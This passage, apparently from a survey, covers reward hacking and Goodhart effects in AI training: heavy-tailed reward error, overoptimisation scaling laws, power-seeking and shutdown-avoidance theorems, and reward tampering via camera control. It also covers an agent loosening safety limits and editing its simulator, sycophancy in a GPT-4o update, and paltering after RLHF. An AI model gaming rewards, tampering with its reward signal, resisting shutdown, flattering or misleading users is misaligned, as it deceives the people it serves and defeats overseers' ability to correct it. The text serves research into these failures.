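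The heavy-tailed theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which could still allow V to rise. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed value. A policy at that value can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other replies slip.

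Designers could rule out the problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but when the true value has a heavy tail, the reward would no longer reflect real differences between extreme outcomes. A trading agent whose reward was limited in this way, for instance, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### What tests of reward models found

Whether any of this applies in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models look over the range that optimisation can reach. The scores of a model that reads texts of limited length cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the model has only finitely many possible inputs and its scores are therefore bounded.

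Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's replies both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

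Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm developed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own replies. Llama would produce that string with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that gave it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of

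0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would gain only 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026 in average reward. For the same divergence, best-of-n sampling could pick the best of about 1.7 million replies. The exploit is therefore a very poor bargain, which is what light tails predict. But the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. The tests also measured U, and a light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X without proving it.

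Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign, which stretches the extremes but leaves every ranking of outputs unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the stretched scores, with a KL penalty, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Its ratings rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. Checking only whether a reward model ranks outputs correctly would therefore miss a property that changes what training produces.

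In a second experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model directly, using token sequences that didn't have to mean anything. The upper tail of the scores became heavier than a bell curve's, and an outside reward model's ratings again rose and then fell. A tail heavier than a bell curve's can still be light in the formal sense, so the experiment doesn't show that the theorem's conditions were met. But it does show that the tail seen on ordinary text can be a poor guide to the tail an optimiser finds. In both experiments, replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse.

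### When error and value are linked

The reassuring theorems for light tails assume that error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, and that weaker assumptions which look sufficient often aren't.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V follows a bell curve with variance 1. The error follows a bell curve with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet a score of 10 almost never comes from a true value of 10, because an output of middling quality with a large error is far more likely. They say that the expected true value falls to 0 as the score rises. With these distributions it approaches 1, the top of the middling range, but in either case it stops growing.

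Other researchers have dropped the assumption of independence altogether. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first let V and X be jointly normal with covariance c, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If V has variance a and X has variance b, then for high thresholds

E[V | U > u] ≈ u × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Assuming V varies more than X, the fraction is positive, so the true value still rises without limit. The fraction always has the same sign as the overall correlation between U and V. If V and X are jointly normal, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal on ordinary outputs therefore stays positively correlated with it, however hard anyone optimises. The correlation between V and X changes how far the true value falls short of the score, but it cannot produce a case like the silent teacher.

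The outcome is much worse in their second example. V is never negative and averages 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when V is smallest. Selecting for a high score drives V towards zero, its minimum. With one choice of settings, the expected true value is about 0.14 for outputs scoring above 10 and about 0.003 for those scoring above 20. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. This reversal comes from the particular way the example ties V to X, so it isn't a general rule, but it shows that the outcome depends on more than the error's tail.

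El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse outcomes. A designer who measured only the average and spread of the error at each level would not detect the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more concrete case, a recommender system whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy estimated user satisfaction correctly except that it assumed tastes would drift more slowly than they did. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy and true satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available version had a true score of 56,539. The simulation shows how one wrong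 assumption can produce errors that are largest where the proxy is highest, though the model is very simple and they don't offer it as strong evidence about real recommenders.

In practice, a large error may go with lower value because whatever produces the error also damages the output, as the stock phrases did in the over-optimised summaries. The reward may also leave out something people value, which the policy then sacrifices for a higher score.

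### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how true value changes as optimisation against a reward model increases. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. Here V is the gold score, which can be measured exactly at any point.

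The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found a formula for each method of optimisation:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and researchers estimate the constants α and β separately for each method and reward model. The score rises at first because the αd term dominates, but the β term later overtakes it. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25, and would return to its starting value at 25 nats.

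These formulas come from trial and error rather than from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As their size increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

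The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

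Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, the two curves looked much more alike. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

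The independent bell-curve model cannot explain these results, because in that model V always rises with U. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the α term to this ordinary kind of error, and the β term mainly to policies reaching outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their results also seem to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in open reward models, since light-tailed, independent error should not make true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think error and value are most likely linked. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

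The gold model belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so it may have shared mistakes with them that would go unnoticed. The experiments also don't cover outputs that please a human judge without being what the judge really wants.

Later work has looked at how much data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concluded that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

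√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Their theory treats the true values of possible replies as independent draws from a bell curve. A budget of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. There is a second ceiling because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data say nothing about any other reply. The best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average.

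They tested the dependence on M by varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score found by best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the best achievable gain by about 40%.

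Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy. Their theory gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold score falls afterwards. They didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human judges in these tests. They also note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce the decline.

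### Accurate on the data, wrong at the optimum

Engineers normally check a reward model by measuring its error on examples like those it was trained on. This error can be very low even when the policy that maximises the reward model is terrible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this error-regret mismatch. Regret is the true value lost by using a given policy instead of the best one, scaled so that 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst.

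Suppose that, in the frozen lake example from the beginning, a reward model gives the two safe replies exactly their true values, 8 and 3, but gives the reckless reply 9 instead of −10. The base policy produces the reckless reply 1% of the time, so the average error on its outputs is 0.01 × 19 = 0.19, about 1% of the range of true values. The policy that maximises this reward model always gives the reckless reply, and its regret is 1. If the base policy produced the reckless reply only once in a million times, the average error would be 0.000019, but the regret would still be 1.

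The paper calls a set of training conditions safe if every reward model with a low enough average error leads to a policy with low regret. Conditions that give every possible action some chance of appearing are safe if the permitted error is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest action, and a language model has so many possible replies that some must be extremely rare. For any fixed level of error, the conditions are unsafe if some bad policy relies on behaviour that the data hardly cover.

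Collecting more varied data may not solve this. A chatbot can answer a request for bomb-making instructions in countless styles, for example in another language or with a cat emoji replacing every space. A reward model may learn to penalise harmful answers in all the common styles and still give a high score to one it hardly saw. With 1,000 such styles, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of the data, however the designer divides the examples. The paper proves that if there are enough bad policies with no behaviour in common, no distribution of training data is safe. It proves a similar result for training that penalises moving away from the starting policy, as in RLHF.

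These are worst-case results. A single badly wrong reward model makes the conditions count as unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce it. Neural networks often do better than worst-case theory suggests, and the authors call their results only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

Optimisation searches for high scores wherever they are, so it makes the bad case more likely than random sampling would. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes optimisation as pushing a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

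## What maximisation does to values the reward leaves out

A proxy can accurately measure one thing people value and still have a bad optimum, because it leaves out others. Suppose a scheduling assistant divides a person's ten free hours a week between exercise and friends. The person values *a* hours of exercise and *b* hours with friends at ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. The assistant's reward counts only the hours of exercise.

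| Hours of exercise (proxy) | Hours with friends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

The first four extra hours of exercise make the person better off. Past an even split between exercise and time with friends, the value falls, slowly at first. The last six minutes of exercise raise the proxy by 1% but lower the value more than the previous 4.9 hours did. A near-maximal score is a bad sign here because the assistant can reach it only by cutting the time with friends to almost nothing.

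### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward has this effect. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people prefer more of each. A constraint limits how much of them the world can hold at once. A robot pursues a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them, until the proxy approaches the highest value the constraint allows.

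If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by converting some of it into a rewarded attribute.

A minimum need not be terrible, so the main theorem adds two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worth less than u. Second, some missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Full optimisation of any incomplete proxy then pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the guarantee fails without compactness.

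Diminishing returns usually provide the compactness. The paper defines the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the amount of the attribute, U is utility and C measures the use of resources. This is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on the attribute. In the schedule the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. In the last row of the table, time is worth about 0.1 per hour when spent on exercise and 1,000 per hour when spent with friends. The theorem applies if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, along with some technical conditions.

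The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, but the proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. Optimising the proxy can first raise utility to 20, with all four attributes at 5, but utility ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. It falls no further because the limit applies to squares, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

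Diminishing returns are the most plausible of the premises, because few people treat two things they value as interchangeable when one of them is about to disappear. If the person in the first example did treat exercise and friends that way, so that utility was a + b, every split would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm.

It is less clear that missing attributes can fall very far. If a weekly dinner guaranteed half an hour with friends, exercise could take up at most 9.5 hours, and that split has a value of 1.56. This is much worse than an even split, but better than the 0.67 of someone who started with only twelve minutes of exercise. Laws, budgets and physical barriers set such floors, and a narrow system may have no access to most of what people value. But resources can be scarce even within a small task, as space is in the silent teacher's transcript.

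The model also assumes that the reward can always increase. A thermostat's reward stops increasing once the room is warm enough, so burning more fuel gains nothing.

### Protecting what the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that two changes to the model can make optimisation beneficial again. One is to require the robot to leave every missing attribute unchanged. A gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, because no other attribute has changed. Suppose the person spends one hour exercising and four with friends, and wastes five. An assistant that must preserve the four hours with friends can use the wasted hours to raise exercise to six, which increases the value from 1.39 to 3.18, close to the best possible. If all ten hours were already in use, the assistant could not add any exercise.

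It is hard to make the robot protect things nobody has listed. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, approaches this with attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various auxiliary goals. The method is meant to keep the right goal achievable by keeping many goals achievable. Even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds, and the method also worked in richer environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Turner doesn't present it as a reliable way to stop agents from seeking power.

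The second change is to let people revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case a robot destroys a vast amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest plan is then to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up a missing attribute only to gain more of a rewarded one. People can then reward whichever attributes are currently most sensitive. In the schedule, they would reward exercise until it reached five hours and then stop. Utility rises at every step if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. With both changes, and some further conditions on U and C, the process reaches the best possible state.

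To revise the reward well, people must know what matters most to them at each moment, including things they couldn't have included in the original reward. The robot must also not obstruct the revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this second requirement but don't show how to meet it.

### Why control helps with most rewards

An agent that is maximising one reward will usually earn less of it if people switch the agent off or give it a different reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the resulting worry into theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

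POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the highest expected return available from s, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can settle either in its current state or in one other, the current state has a power of 2/3, and each further option raises that figure.

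The paper defines what "most" reward functions favour by counting the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent that maximises long-run average reward can end up shut down or in any of three other states, and the four states have different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18. With a thousand possible final states, shutdown would be optimal for one assignment in a thousand. By the same reasoning, most reward functions for Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

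This way of counting gives every assignment equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and don't establish whether training produces such policies. Power over an environment also isn't the same as power over people. Staying alive in Pac-Man harms nobody, and the paper leaves open when power-seeking would disempower others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

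Far-sightedness matters because options are valuable only to an agent that will use them later. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, and in the paper's main example the direction with more options is then no more likely to be optimal than the other.

Optimality matters less than the first theorems suggest. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the example of a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't optimise anything, but it chooses B for five of the six settings. It is "retargetable" because changing the setting can switch its choice from A to B, unlike a rule that always chooses A. Most settings of a retargetable decision-maker lead to the larger set of outcomes, and an agent usually has to keep operating to reach that set. Turner argues that useful training methods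 are often retargetable. This extends the result to many imperfect agents, but it still only counts settings, so the objection about how designers choose them still applies.

### Securing the reward itself

Even a signal that covered everything people value could lead to a bad optimum, because an agent might learn to control the signal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to do this. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box that always displays an accurate rating, between 0 and 1, of how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward.

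Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test these by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the best way to get more reward is to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering.

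This also makes the thermostat example less reassuring. An agent whose reward has a maximum has no reason to seek more than that, but it can still try to make the maximum more secure. In Cohen's example, an agent spends resources on protection from comets because a slightly lower risk of losing its reward is an improvement. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the danger as competition for energy that leaves people with none for growing food.

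The argument depends on several assumptions, including these five:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the source its designers intended, which here is the box.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Taking lasting control of the reward is possible.

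The agent must also be able to succeed against people who try to stop it.

The most disputed step is from understanding reward to pursuing it. Critics accept that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from, but deny that it would necessarily seek that reward. A monk may realise that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because he fears it would make him care about the wrong things. Similarly, reward might shape an agent's goals during training without becoming one of them. This objection is about what training produces, so it doesn't apply to a reward-optimal policy.

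The assumption about initial bias is also open to dispute, and Cohen says it depends on the task. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that people could be persuaded to tamper with, so a rational agent wouldn't bother to test the second. An agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers has much less reason to ignore the alternative. Cohen would like researchers to study whether training can create a strong bias towards the intended source of reward.

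The assumption of rational planning doesn't have to hold either. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't meet it, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explores designs that remove the incentive to tamper. For example, an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, although it might still gain by covering the camera.

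If the argument is right, a very high reward counts against a policy even when the box is accurate. Suppose the world has been at 0.6 and the camera then reports 0.9999 for a year. A piece of paper in front of the camera is a much more likely explanation than a nearly perfect world.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers can also cause trouble by rewarding something that people want only as a step towards something else, as in the boat race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. At the common state and the instrumental goal, the agent can try to move on or stay. At each step, an attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε. The instrumental goal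 leads to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and yields a reward of 99. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, one-twentieth of M.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving round the cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 |
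| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The policy that maximises the proxy stops one step short of the terminal goal and stays there, which gives the worst possible true average. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal would have the same effect. An error that is small relative to M is enough because the agent can collect it at every step, but can collect M only about once every hundred steps.

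Ordinary reward learning can produce this error. When people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual method assumes they prefer the clip with more reward, but they may prefer a clip because the agent is heading towards a good outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough suitable comparisons of single steps, the learned reward reflects each state's future prospects instead of its immediate worth. They point to an Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, collecting learned reward.

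They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the proxy rewards each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the highest-scoring therapist keeps asking patients to resist for only one minute. A similar mistake could make an agent resist shutdown, by a different route from Turner's. If people want the agent to switch itself off and the proxy rewards steps towards doing so, the agent earns more by repeating those steps and never finishing.

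The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example. According to the paper, its formal definition of this mistake is probably too strict for real learned rewards. Some ways of rewarding progress, such as potential-based shaping, avoid the problem.

### Judging outcomes and judging actions

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of objective. A consequentialist objective scores what happens, while a deontological one scores the agent's actions directly, as when designers train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also lets a capable agent choose from an enormous range of strategies.

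The silent teacher's reward was based on an outcome, what the student said next. A judge who rated the teacher's own turns for helpfulness would have had no reason to reward blank lines. Scoring actions isn't a complete safeguard, since the reward model behind the garbled summaries also scored the text itself. But if a judge scores a reply before anyone acts on it, the policy can't gain reward by controlling later events, because they can't affect the score.

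Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an uninformed reward function, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines, so on this account only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

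### How much information a safe reward needs

The paper then proves a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability slightly above the value of maximising an uninformed reward. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 million choices.

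The factor 1/p appears because designers fix the reward before the agent learns what is possible. Naming one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the designers need a long list of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent maintaining an electricity grid's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

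That estimate is probably too high. D depends on how much information it takes to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one fully. If one outcome in a billion is safe, about 30 bits are enough.

The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a value, and p then measures how attainable a group is. They argue that p could remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This seems doubtful for broad groups such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt", which covers a vast number of outcomes. A capable agent could very likely reach one of them. If p is close to 1, the bound falls to a few bits.

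The grid example is persuasive even without the estimate. The agent earns reward for having fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could fix either exploit after seeing it, but they couldn't list every possible exploit in advance.

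The theorem doesn't cover designers who keep correcting the reward while the agent works, which the authors think could make it less important to get the reward right at the start. They also leave open when a system is safe if its developers stop training it before deployment. Such a system no longer explicitly optimises an objective, though it may behave as if it did.

### The right amount of capability

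If designers can't specify a safe reward, they can limit how hard the agent optimises an unsafe one. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ chooses at random among the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that, however little information the designers can provide, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better result than π₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law.

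The frozen lake example follows the same pattern if the chatbot's original behaviour serves as π₀.

| Pressure λ | Share of reckless replies | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.25 | 5.87 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 5.58 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 24% | 6.58 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 87% | 8.60 | −7.65 |

Light pressure mostly replaces the vague reply with the careful one. Stronger pressure moves the probability to the reckless reply.

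The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't show designers how to find it. The proxy column rises all the way down the table, so designers couldn't tell from it that 0.3 is better than 1. The gain is also modest, since always giving the careful reply would have a value of 8. Marklund and colleagues call reducing the risk without giving up so much capability an important open problem.

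## High scores earned by pleasing or placating people

The reckless reply about the frozen lake scored highest because it was warm and confident. When a reward comes from people's approval, or from a judge that imitates it, a policy can raise its score by making a reply more agreeable without making it more useful. Language models trained on such rewards have learned to flatter, to sound confident while saying little, to evade questions, and to give stock reassurance or lectures. Most of this reads like ordinary conversation, so it is harder to notice than the silent teacher's blank lines.

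### Flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual term for a model telling people what they want to hear. Lambert cites a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet, a claim the model called "incredibly powerful".

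OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

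A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make flattery the reward-optimal policy. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest reply scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.2. At 40%, the honest reply scores 6.4 and the flattering one 6.6, so the optimal policy switches entirely to flattery.

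OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the update. Its tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so this one relied partly on the same signal that training had just raised. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

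This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. The account is much stronger evidence that approval ratings failed to detect flattery than that they caused it.

### Confident emptiness

A reply can also please people by sounding informed. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how RLHF affects it, mainly in a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. A customer wanted a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of features for three products. For the cheapest, the researchers marked the feature as present, marked it as absent, or left the entry blank. They then compared small Llama models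 before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The figures below show how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase.

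Training might have confused the model about the products, or it might have loosened the link between what the model represented as true and what it claimed. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief p from the probability it gave to an answer in a multiple-choice question. They recorded its claim y as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

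where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims follow its beliefs in reverse. A score near 1 means that claims hardly depend on beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29, which suggests that the link had loosened, although multiple-choice probabilities are only an indirect measure of belief.

The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading speech and estimated how each affected the value of the customer's eventual choice.

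| Kind of speech | Rise after RLHF | Effect on choice before | Effect on choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent language without content | 39.8% | not significant | not significant |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers | 26.8% | −0.15 | not significant |
| Paltering: true statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering became more common and more harmful. It is also hard for a customer to detect, because every statement is true and the harm comes from what the assistant leaves out.

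On two other sets of questions, the four kinds rose by only about 4% to 10%. The counts also depend on labels from another language model. Those labels matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but agreement among the judges was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false claims about features are firmer evidence because the researchers knew what each table contained.

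A judge with a checklist can reward emptiness too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied rubric rewards, in which a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria. In the simplest case the reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. If deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care has the same weight as a reminder to drink water, both earn the same reward. The reminder is far easier to learn.

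The researchers tested this before training anything, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size of change as rewording an answer produced. A policy could therefore drop the most important advice, mention one more item and still earn a much higher reward.

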